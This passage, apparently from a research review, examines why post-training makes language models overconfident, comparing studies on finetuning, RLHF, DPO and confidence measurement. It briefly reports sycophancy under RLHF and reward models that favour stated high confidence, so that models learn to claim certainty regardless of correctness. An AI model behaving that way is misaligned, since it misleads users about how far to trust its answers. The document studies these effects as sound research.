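| Format | Opening bracket | Accuracy, ECE and confidence close to the base model with five examples |
| Choice | Answer letter | Overconfident |
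| Mixed | Both | Overconfident |

The researchers trained all three versions with LoRA to limit overfitting. For the same reason, they varied the type of bracket and replaced the letters with lowercase letters or numbers in some of the training data. They then tested the models on MMLU without solved examples. The format version had learned to open with a bracket, so it no longer needed examples to be calibrated.

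This is good evidence that finetuning on answers causes the overconfidence, since the model, data and training method were otherwise the same. Training the model to spot duplicate questions also made it overconfident on an exam covering 57 subjects, so overconfidence can spread far beyond narrow training data. The result fits well with the argument from single answers, which explains why the probability of the trained letter rises. The confusion of format with answer explains why finetuning for style would affect that probability.

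The experiment has weaknesses, however. The format version may have kept its calibration only because it changed less, since learning to open a bracket is much easier than learning to spot duplicates. Measuring how far the weights moved in each version would help test this. The separation wasn't perfect either, because training on the bracket also affected the probability of the letters and vice versa. The evidence also comes from only one model, one finetuning task and one test.

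### Why this doesn't carry over to open-ended answers

Free text has no bracket to separate format from answer. If a model begins its reply to a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", that word determines both the direct style and the answer. If it begins with "The", the answer is still open, but the model may already have made some answers more likely than others. To leave the answer tokens out of the loss, developers would first have to decide which tokens those are. He et al. say it is unclear how to estimate the uncertainties about format and answer for open-ended questions, and present their experiment as a proof of concept.

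The format of a free-text response may not be independent of its answer. Writing out the reasoning first is a format, but it also changes which answer the model reaches. "I don't know" is arguably both a format and an answer. Training only the format would also prevent the model from learning new facts or skills, which is often the purpose of finetuning.

The idea is still useful for choosing what to train. If developers want to change only a model's style, training it on the content of the answers risks worsening its calibration without helping to change the style.

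### Less varied internal features

A different explanation concerns a model's features, the list of numbers with which its last layer represents the text so far. The model computes its logits from these numbers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, argue that finetuning makes the features less varied and that this harms calibration on unfamiliar questions. They base the argument on a theorem that Oh and colleagues proposed for image–text models:

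error on unfamiliar data ≤ error on finetuning data + d / σ(min) + Δ + sampling error

The error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and that of an ideally calibrated predictor, so it lies between 0 and 1. Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the lowest total error any single predictor could achieve on both kinds of data. The sampling error shrinks as the finetuning dataset grows.

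σ(min), the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix, measures how varied the features are. We calculate it after rescaling every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is the variance in the direction in which the features vary least. For two features with a positive correlation r, σ(min) is 1 − r. If they are uncorrelated, σ(min) is 1 and d / σ(min) is 2. If their correlation is 0.9, σ(min) is 0.1 and d / σ(min) is 20. If the two features are always equal, σ(min) is 0 and d / σ(min) is unbounded.

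If two features always rise and fall together in the finetuning data, the model can't learn from that data how to treat a text in which they differ. An exam question may be such a text, so the model's confidence on it could be almost anything.

But the theorem gives no useful limit on calibration error. After rescaling, the average variance across all directions is exactly 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1, and d / σ(min) is always at least d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 features, so for this model the theorem only guarantees that a number between 0 and 1 is no larger than some number above 2,304, which is true however well or badly the model is calibrated. Much of this looseness comes from a step in the proof that replaces the difference between two errors, which can't exceed 1, with their ratio, which can be any size. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems "quite loose" for models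 with many features.

The proof also mistakenly applies the triangle inequality to squared differences, for which it doesn't hold. For example, the squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared differences between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.5. The theorem remains true only because its right-hand side is so large.

Even a tighter version of the bound would rest on assumptions that fit language models poorly:

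| Assumption | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| The prediction is a sum of separate functions of each feature | Yes for logits, but not for probabilities after softmax |
| Each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution in both kinds of data | Unlikely, because conversations and exam questions differ in topic and style |
| Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution | Not guaranteed; the supporting theory concerns infinitely wide networks |
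| The right answer to a given input is the same in both kinds of data | Mostly for facts, less so for how a reply should begin |
| There are only two possible answers | No; Huang and colleagues restate the theorem for any number |
| The smallest singular value is above zero | Probably, but it may be tiny |

The theorem also assumes fixed features, but finetuning changes them. Those changes can affect Δ and the error on the finetuning data, so a fall in σ(min) alone wouldn't show that calibration gets worse.

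### Evidence on variety

The idea could still be right without the theorem, but the experiments give it little support. Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data and found that a score combining 1 / σ(min) with the ECE on familiar data correlated strongly with errors on unfamiliar data. Because the score combines the two, the correlation doesn't show how much variety matters. The paper also lists smallest singular values between 2.1 and 6.6 for its best networks, which can't be the quantity in the theorem because that is never above 1.

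Their experiments with CLIP are more informative because they test variety separately. The researchers added self-distillation, in which the model learns from a slowly updated average of its own earlier versions, and a penalty that encourages varied features. Average ECE on the five less familiar image collections was 0.184 with the main training loss alone, 0.180 with only the variety penalty added, 0.077 with only self-distillation added, and 0.079 with both, so nearly all of the improvement came from self-distillation.

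It isn't clear that finetuning reduces variety in language models. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier work for that claim, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Across checkpoints from the supervised finetuning of a Llama 3.1 8B model, effective rank rose steadily. Effective rank is high when the features' variance is spread evenly over many directions.

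However, effective rank can rise while the smallest singular value falls. Suppose four directions hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variance before finetuning, and 33%, 33%, 33% and 1% afterwards. The effective rank rises from 2.6 to 3.1, but the smallest share falls from 10% to 1%. Li and colleagues also studied a broad mixture of instructions, so finetuning on narrow data might still make features less varied.

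Li and colleagues' interpretation is also a problem for the idea. They suggest that the higher effective rank reflects memorised instructions and comes with a loss of robustness on unfamiliar data, whereas Huang and colleagues link greater variety to better calibration on such data. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) adds that supervised finetuning moves a model's internal structures further from the base model than reinforcement learning does. But a large change in the features doesn't have to make them less varied.

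## Is instruction finetuning responsible, or the preference training after it?

Both stages can make a model overconfident, and much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in what they compare. Instruction finetuning alone can raise calibration error above the base model's, though the increase varies greatly between models. Preference training tends to raise it further, mainly when the starting model is still fairly well calibrated. The best-known result in defence of RLHF came from a model that finetuning had already made overconfident.

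### Evidence against instruction finetuning

After testing how Alpaca and OpenAssistant affect LLaMA-7B, Zhu and colleagues tested RLHF, starting from the model they had trained on Alpaca for three epochs. Their reward model, which scores responses, was another copy of LLaMA. They trained it on GPT-4's rankings of answers that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older open model had given to Alpaca's instructions. They then trained the language model for three epochs with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, using LoRA to save compute.

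Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF caused no significant rise in ECE on ordinary text, names or MMLU, and that ECE didn't climb over the three epochs. They conclude that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-finetuned. In their list of findings, they make the stronger claim that RLHF helps maintain calibration. The experiment can't show that, because it has no comparison run that trained for equally long without RLHF.

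Huang and colleagues did not use preference training. They finetuned three base models on each of three instruction datasets, then tested them on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows ECE after ordinary finetuning.

| Finetuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.343 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.341 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.353 |

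Their charts show calibration getting worse after finetuning on Tulu 3 alone. The Tulu 3 mixture covers mathematics and precise instruction following as well as chat, so even fairly broad data don't fully prevent the decline. For comparison, Proskurina and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.012 for a Mistral 7B base model on the same test, though with a different set-up.

The damage depends heavily on the model. Gemma's ECE was about 0.34 or 0.35 whichever dataset it trained on, while Llama's was three times as high after Alpaca as after OpenHermes. The paper also reports HellaSwag results, but those for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca are identical, probably because of a copying error.

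### Evidence against preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised finetuning only, and one with supervised finetuning followed by DPO. The two finetuned versions come from Zephyr, an open project that released its models after each stage. When the models answered open questions in full sentences, the DPO version's semantic confidence was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two versions were better calibrated.

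This comparison separates the two stages, so it is much better evidence about which one is responsible than a comparison between a base model and a finished instruct model. But it covers only one model lineage and one method of preference training.

The result fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts that cross-entropy training leaves a model calibrated on data like its training data. DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks have different objectives, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't rule out a calibrated model after such training, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration.

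The theory also doesn't fully explain why the supervised version did well, because that version was trained on about 200,000 general conversations written by ChatGPT, not on trivia quizzes or maths tests. It kept more of its calibration than the theory guarantees, perhaps because a dataset that large was varied enough to preserve it.

### What each kind of training rewards

The training objective could strongly affect calibration. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Its cross-entropy loss on the group is lowest when it answers A with probability 0.7.

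Now suppose reinforcement learning gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

This increases linearly up to p = 1, so the model gets the most reward by answering A every time. Its semantic confidence is then 100%, while its accuracy is 70%.

This is an improvement for a user who wants a single answer. If A is correct 70% of the time and B the other 30%, a model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, while one that samples A and B in those proportions is right only 58% of the time. But the user can no longer detect the uncertainty by asking again, because every sample gives the same answer.

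### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame a related effect called preference collapse. A model has collapsed, in this sense, if it favours the preferred response more strongly than people do:

π(w) / (π(w) + π(l)) > P(people prefer w to l)

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected response.

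The RLHF objective shows how this can happen. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. For two responses with rewards r(1) and r(2), the best solution is

odds after training = odds before × exp((r(1) − r(2)) / β)

where the odds are the probability of response 1 divided by that of response 2. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer response 1. DPO aims for the same solution.

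Suppose 70% of people prefer response 1. The difference in reward is log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and the formula gives these results:

| Probability of response 1 before | β | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 70% | 1 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |

Only the first row matches the split in people's preferences. In the second row, the starting model already had the right split, and training counted the preference a second time. The last row uses a typical β for DPO, and it turns a 70% majority into near certainty. Real training usually stops short of the best solution, which reduces the effect. But many datasets record only one judgement per pair, so every preference looks unanimous and training keeps widening the gap between the two answers. Supervised finetuning has the same problem when each prompt has only one answer.

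Collapse does little harm to calibration if the two responses differ only in style. If most people prefer short replies, for example, a model that always replies briefly hasn't become wrong about anything. But Xiao and colleagues argue that collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

The claim that collapse causes overconfidence has the least support. The results show that models are overconfident after preference training, but not that models with more collapse are more overconfident. A better test would be to train the same model separately with several values of β and measure collapse and calibration each time.

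### The models behind the collapse argument

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on a mixture of MMLU, medical exam questions and OpenBookQA, and separately on ARC-Challenge. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave the answer letter. They also chart the Llama model's ECE after pretraining, supervised finetuning and preference training, but give exact values only for the finished models.

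| Model | Described as | Accuracy, mixture | ECE, mixture | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | DPO | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.132 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Vicuna 7B | RLHF | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.085 |

Two of the labels are doubtful, including Vicuna's. The paper's appendix describes Vicuna as Llama 2 finetuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised finetuning. If the appendix is right, Vicuna is evidence against the collapse argument, because it became overconfident without any preference training. Its ECE on the mixture was not much lower than OLMo's. On a second measure, which averages the calibration error over all the option letters, Vicuna was the worst of the four models (0.098, against 0.087 to 0.095 for the others).

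The paper calls its Llama model a DPO model but links to the final release of Tulu 3, which also went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model's ECE of 0.195 therefore probably reflects instruction finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning combined.

Xiao and colleagues also chose models with notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its training stages were unclear and partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. This choice suits their main aim of testing a remedy, but it weakens their claim that the problem is universal. Their remedy was further supervised finetuning on exam questions, so supervised training can also undo overconfidence when its data resemble the test.

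### Reward models that favour confident wording

Preference training could also raise confidence more directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence before and after PPO or DPO. The supervised versions gave a wide range of scores, but after preference training the scores were mostly near the top of the scale. This held for both training methods and both datasets, one of which was CommonsenseQA.

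They trace this to the reward models, which tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of how good the responses are. Suppose two replies contain the same wrong answer, but one adds "confidence: 9 out of 10" and the other "confidence: 3 out of 10". If the first gets the higher reward, training will teach the language model to state 9 more often, whether or not its answer is right.

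The bias explains verbalised confidence better than it explains answer letters or repeated samples. A model could learn to write "9 out of 10" without changing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. Preference collapse, by contrast, changes the probabilities of whole responses and needn't affect the confidence the model states, so the two explanations are compatible. A wide range of stated scores doesn't prove that the supervised models were well calibrated, because they might have given high scores to wrong answers.

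Sycophancy may also worsen calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites research in which RLHF made models more likely to agree with users, so that their confidence follows the user's beliefs instead of the evidence.

### Measurements after each stage

He and colleagues also measured confidence after preference training, using published Llama models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that simulates RLHF. Confidence on MMLU rose with supervised finetuning and rose further with preference training.

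Preference data seem to mix format with answer in much the same way as instruction data. A ranking records that one response is better than another, but not whether it is more correct or just better presented.

*The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) extended this kind of comparison to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It followed Llama and Mistral models through successive training stages and counted the wrong answers they gave with high confidence. It also measured how strongly each model favoured a single token at the start of its answer, and found that this increased at every stage, including supervised finetuning.

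The final Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B made 852 confident errors, which were 3.83% of its answers. That was 13.7 times as many as the base model made and 37% more than the model made after DPO, which implies about 62 for the base model and 620 after DPO. Finetuning and DPO together therefore added about 560 confident errors, and the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that followed added about 230.

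However, a count of confident errors doesn't measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 10,000 questions with 95% confidence will make about 500 confident errors. A base model that is rarely confident will make very few, so the ratio of 13.7 partly reflects the base model's low count. One would also need to know how many confident answers were right to distinguish worse calibration from more frequent confidence.

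The paper describes confident errors as an intrinsic failure of "unconstrained reward optimization". That can't be the whole explanation, because the sharpening began in supervised finetuning, which has no reward, and DPO is constrained by its β, which limits how far the model moves from the reference model.

ECE figures for models trained on Tulu 3 data also suggest that the training after instruction finetuning worsens calibration. After Huang and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B on the Tulu 3 mixture, it had an ECE of 0.050 and an accuracy of 65% on MMLU. The finished Tulu model that Xiao and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.195 and an accuracy of 62% on their mixture of exams. The questions, prompts and base models differ, so the later stages may not account for the entire gap. But the gap is far larger than binning usually causes, and harder questions are an unlikely explanation because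 the accuracies are similar.

For reasoning models, the answer also depends on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns from a stronger model's predictions on them. The paper measured confidence before, during and after chain-of-thought.

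The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. Supervised finetuning used correct solutions from a teacher model, so the finished solutions tended to look alike and had similar confidence whether they were right or wrong, which made confidence less useful for choosing among them. After distillation, confidence in finished solutions was misleading, and filtering by it made the combined answer worse. The ranking of the three methods would therefore depend on the stage of reasoning.

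### The same data with three training methods

Different stages normally use different data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by training Qwen3 4B on identical data with the supervised finetuning that improved its calibration, with DPO, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones.

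| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After supervised finetuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |

DPO gave results similar to GRPO's. Reinforcement learning didn't make calibration worse, and ECE fell slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. If a model's average confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy rises from 79% to 82%, the gap between them shrinks from 16 to 13 points, even though the model is no better at judging whether its answers are correct. AUROC barely changed, which supports this explanation.

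The experiment is good evidence that the training objective affects calibration, but its design favoured supervised finetuning. The test tasks matched the training data, and some of the examples trained the model directly to judge its own answers. Ordinary instruction data contain few such examples.

Xie and colleagues started with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and they conclude that supervised finetuning can repair the damage reinforcement learning does to calibration. Their figures show the repair, but the cause of the original damage is less clear because the comparison starts after Qwen's developers had completed several stages of post-training.

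### Does post-training always harm calibration?

Part of the disagreement might be about an effect that isn't general. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared base and instruct versions of models from six families on five multiple-choice benchmarks, without solved examples in the prompt. Calibration improved after post-training, as measured by a lower ECE, in a few cases, including OLMo 7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, and Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU.

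Most of these exceptions disappeared under a stricter measure, static calibration error (SCE), which compares probability with accuracy separately for each option letter and averages the results. Unlike ECE on top answers, SCE also counts errors in the probabilities a model gives to options other than its top answer. Where ECE had fallen, SCE rose or barely changed. When the researchers used SCE with the probabilities of answer letters, calibration worsened for every model on every task.

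The models also ranked in a similar order across tasks by the size of the change, with OLMo 7B always changing the most and Qwen2 72B the least. Oh and Hwang think this is mainly because of the data and algorithms each developer used in post-training, since the models have similar architectures. Model size is another possibility, because the Qwen model was also the largest. They also rank the models by percentage change, which looks large when the base model's error was small. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 100%, while a larger rise from 0.10 to 0.15 counts as 50%.

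These results make it harder to argue that post-training doesn't affect calibration, but they don't show which stage is responsible. Neither does the comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites when it says that both instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration.

### Why the studies disagree

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

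| Study | Training compared | Test questions | Confidence from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Finetuning of all weights, then PPO with LoRA | Unlike the finetuning data | Token probability | Finetuning harms calibration; PPO adds little |
| Huang and colleagues | Finetuning only | Mostly unlike the finetuning data | Answer probability | Finetuning harms calibration |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Finetuning, then DPO | Mostly unlike the finetuning data | 50 samples | DPO version is clearly the worst |
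| He and colleagues | Finetuning, then preference training | Unlike the finetuning data | Answer letter | Confidence rises at each stage |
| Xie and colleagues | Finetuning, GRPO or DPO from one instruct model | Same tasks as the training data | Token probability or self-judgement | Finetuning repairs calibration; the others change little |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Huang and colleagues find that supervised finetuning gives worse calibration than the base model, while Nakkiran and colleagues mainly compare it with DPO and find it better calibrated. Both findings are true if supervised finetuning raises calibration error somewhat and DPO raises it much more.

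The most convincing explanation for why PPO did no harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is that the model was already overconfident. It had been finetuned for three passes over a small, repetitive dataset, the most harmful finetuning they tested. Xie and colleagues also started from an overconfident model and found that reinforcement learning made it no worse. The DPO run in the Mistral comparison began with a model that was still fairly well calibrated, so its calibration had more room to worsen. However, confident errors in the Tulu 3 model kept growing after DPO, so an overconfident model can still get worse.

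LoRA is probably part of the explanation too. Zhu and colleagues compared full instruction finetuning with RLHF that used LoRA, so the two stages differed in how many weights they trained as well as in the objective. They also found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction finetuning. Their PPO run may have changed the model too little to affect its calibration. By contrast, the Zephyr developers trained all the weights in their DPO run.

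Differences in the data could explain why supervised finetuning appeared much more harmful in one study than in another. Zephyr's supervised dataset was many times larger than the roughly 11,000 pairs in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of datasets, and Zhu and colleagues expected larger and more varied instruction data to do less damage. But size can't be the only factor, because Gemma was badly overconfident after training on the much larger Tulu 3 mixture.

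The distance between training and test questions matters most for Xie and colleagues' result. It explains why supervised finetuning could improve calibration there but worsen it on MMLU after training on Alpaca. It explains less of the Mistral result, where the supervised model did well on questions that its training conversations hardly covered.

Some of the remaining differences between results may come from how researchers measured confidence. Cole and colleagues found that agreement between samples stays more reliable after instruction finetuning than the probability of a written answer. Supervised finetuning may therefore look worse in tests with answer letters than in those with open questions and repeated sampling. The published comparison of the three Mistral versions used only sampling, so it can't show whether the supervised version would also look well calibrated on answer letters.

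## Does the result depend on the chat format and on how confidence is read?

Instruct models are usually worse calibrated than their base models, however researchers measure confidence. But the size of the error depends heavily on the prompt, including whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the assistant's. In one experiment, six instruct models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. Post-training therefore seems to distort how models express uncertainty more than it erases the information they hold about it, although the evidence that this information survives is incomplete.

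### Asking the model in 2023

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five models trained with RLHF on questions about trivia, science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They asked each model for an answer and the probability that it was right, and compared this verbalised confidence with what they called the model's conditional probability. Verbalised confidence was typically better calibrated, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

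Each cell in the table gives three ECE values, in this order: conditional probability, verbalised confidence when the model made one guess, and verbalised confidence when it made four guesses and rated each.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
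| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

Much of the improvement came from the extra guesses. With one guess, verbalised confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons but halved it in only three, all on TriviaQA. With four guesses, it halved ECE in eight. Tian and colleagues based the use of several guesses on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. The main exception was Claude 1, whose verbalised confidence was little better than its conditional probability, or worse.

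ChatGPT's calibration also depended on when it rated its confidence. On trivia questions, its ECE was 0.068 when it gave the answer and the rating together, and 0.131 when it gave the rating in a second round.

A lower ECE didn't always mean that confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. For ChatGPT, this score was about the same for conditional probability and a single verbalised guess (0.869 against 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.752 against 0.744 on SciQ), even though the verbalised confidence was closer to the model's accuracy.

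This study estimated conditional probabilities by drawing ten answers per question and counting how many agreed in meaning, because the companies didn't offer token probabilities for many of the models. The result therefore shows that verbalised confidence did better than agreement among ten samples. Later papers, including that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, incorrectly cite it as showing that verbalised confidence did better than probabilities read from logits.

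### Three readings before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found instruct models overconfident on MMLU, and they tested whether asking the models explicitly about their confidence would correct this. They asked about each option of every question separately and recorded the model's confidence in it as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases.

With a plain prompt, mean ECE rose from base to instruct for P(True), from 0.096 to 0.272, and for phrases, from 0.340 to 0.453, as it did for percentages. All six instruct models had a higher ECE than their base versions for all three ways of reading confidence, with and without the chat template. The template raised ECE in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and reading and lowered it in the other six. For P(True), it lowered ECE in three of the six models.

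The verbalised figures need some caution, because the recorded ratings may differ from the ones a user would see. To correct for a bias towards short replies, the researchers scored every possible reply, subtracted the score it would get without the question, and took the reply with the highest result, rather than recording what each model wrote.

The exceptions come from Proskurina and colleagues, who found that the ECE of verbalised confidence fell in six of nine comparisons.

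These results don't contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who compared different ways of reading confidence from the same model, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruct models using the same reading. Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.05 by token probability and 0.10 by verbalised confidence, and its instruct version has 0.25 and 0.15. The instruct model is worse by both readings, but its verbalised confidence is still better calibrated than its token probabilities. Tian and colleagues had no verbalised ratings from base models, so their results couldn't show whether asking for confidence removed the harm from finetuning or only reduced it.

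Even within a single model, verbalised confidence isn't always better calibrated than answer probabilities. In the instruct models that Proskurina and colleagues tested, verbalised confidence had a higher ECE in eight of nine cases and an equal ECE in the ninth. Those models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and chose from listed options, whereas most of the models in the 2023 study were much larger and all answered in free text.

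The language of the question can also affect which measure of confidence is better calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a translation of MMLU questions into African languages. In English, verbalised confidence and token probability had about the same ECE. In the African languages, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability 0.429, and the gap remained on questions where the prompts for the two measures led to the same answer. The gap was small on a second test, in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

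### The same answer after a different prompt

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so a model can give the same answer different token probabilities in different contexts. To measure how much this matters, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open instruct models answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and recomputed the answer's token probability after different prompts.

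The models gave their own answers an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answers by asking for a short guess and a probability. Mean ECE was almost identical, at 0.309 and 0.308, but the models were mostly underconfident after the bare question and always overconfident after the original prompt.

The prompt also changed how token probability ranked the answers. Mean AUROC for token probability was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for verbalised confidence. So for exactly the same answers, verbalised confidence looks clearly better than token probability after the bare question and somewhat worse after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the prompt determined which of the two had the lower ECE.

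Most of the shift came from the instruction, and much of it appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a short answer. This resembles the format problem that makes base models look underconfident without solved examples. A chat model given a question with no instruction would often start with a full sentence, so the probability of a one-word answer is low even if the model's confidence in its content is high. The shift was weaker in base models, and when the models chose from lettered options, the method of reading confidence that had the higher AUROC never changed. Multiple-choice results are therefore less likely to be affected by this problem than results from open questions.

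### Agreement between samples

Repeated sampling partly avoids this problem because it depends less on how a model words its answer. Cole and colleagues compared two measures of confidence, agreement between samples and the probability of the written answer (its likelihood), before and after instruction finetuning. One of their tests was AmbigQA, in which many questions have more than one reasonable interpretation, such as "Where is the World Cup going to be?"

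| Questions | Confidence from | ECE, PaLM → Flan-PaLM | AUROC, PaLM → Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Likelihood | 0.316 → 0.356 | 0.731 → 0.698 |
| AmbigQA | Agreement | 0.120 → 0.137 | 0.821 → 0.794 |
| Unambiguous | Likelihood | 0.141 → 0.098 | 0.843 → 0.833 |
| Unambiguous | Agreement | 0.103 → 0.137 | 0.830 → 0.797 |

On AmbigQA, agreement stayed informative in Flan-PaLM, but likelihood was much less reliable. If Flan-PaLM had to be right on 80% of the questions it answered, it could answer 53% of all the questions when it used agreement to decide which to skip, but only 27% when it used likelihood.

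But agreement already had almost the same advantage in PaLM, so finetuning didn't create it. On unambiguous questions, likelihood predicted correctness better than agreement did in the finetuned model, and the ECE of likelihood was lower than before finetuning. Ambiguity probably explains the difference, because the models wrote out an interpretation of each ambiguous question before answering it, and the likelihood then covers the wording of that interpretation as well as the answer.

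*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) supports sampling more strongly, with a much larger benchmark of 685,000 long answers to science questions from up to 20 models. Only agreement between sampled answers was consistently well calibrated. Instruction tuning pushed token probabilities towards a nearly constant high value, whatever the quality of the answer, and verbalised confidence was also poorly calibrated.

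However, instruction finetuning can also harm calibration when confidence is estimated by sampling. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruct models had miscalibrated semantic confidence. When Tian and colleagues estimated confidence from ten samples, all five models had ECEs above 0.40 on TruthfulQA.

### The ownership experiment

The chat template marks every piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a model trained on this format would be confident in text in the assistant's turn because that text is labeled as its own.

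To test this, the researchers showed the six instruct models the same MMLU questions and answers in two ways. In the assistant version, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains the answer, and the user then asks how confident the assistant is that "your answer" is correct. In the user version, a single user message contains the question, the answer, and a request to judge whether "the answer" is correct. In both versions, they inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer.

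Average confidence was higher in the assistant version by 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. It was higher by a statistically significant amount in all 18 combinations of model and reading, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The larger Qwen3 model's confidence rose by 46 points for phrases, while the larger Llama model's rose by 11 points for P(True) and by less than 3 points each for percentages and phrases.

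The extra confidence went to wrong answers as well as right ones. Some wrong options got near-zero confidence when presented as the user's answers but up to 60% when presented as the assistant's. Since exactly one option is right, a model's four ratings for a question should add up to 100%. The totals were 135% to 243% in the user version, depending on how confidence was read, and 198% to 315% in the assistant version.

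Flattery can't explain this result, because a flattering model would rate the user's answers higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three confidence readings. So did the open models on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, with average gaps of 7.5 to 20 points. For the larger Gemma model, the gap on GSM8K was only 2 or 3 points.

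### Presenting the answer as the user's

The experiment suggests that one remedy is to ask for the model's confidence in a new conversation, with its earlier answer presented as part of the user's message. This takes one extra request and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

The table shows averages over the six models. The base models had no chat template and saw a plain prompt.

| Reading | ECE, base | ECE, assistant's answer | ECE, user's answer | Brier, base | Brier, assistant's answer | Brier, user's answer |
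|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.342 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.288 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

The change removed about half of the difference between instruct and base models for P(True), which was the most accurate reading before the change, but the instruct models' ECE was still twice that of the base models. It removed most of the difference for percentages. With phrases, the instruct models became better calibrated than the base models.

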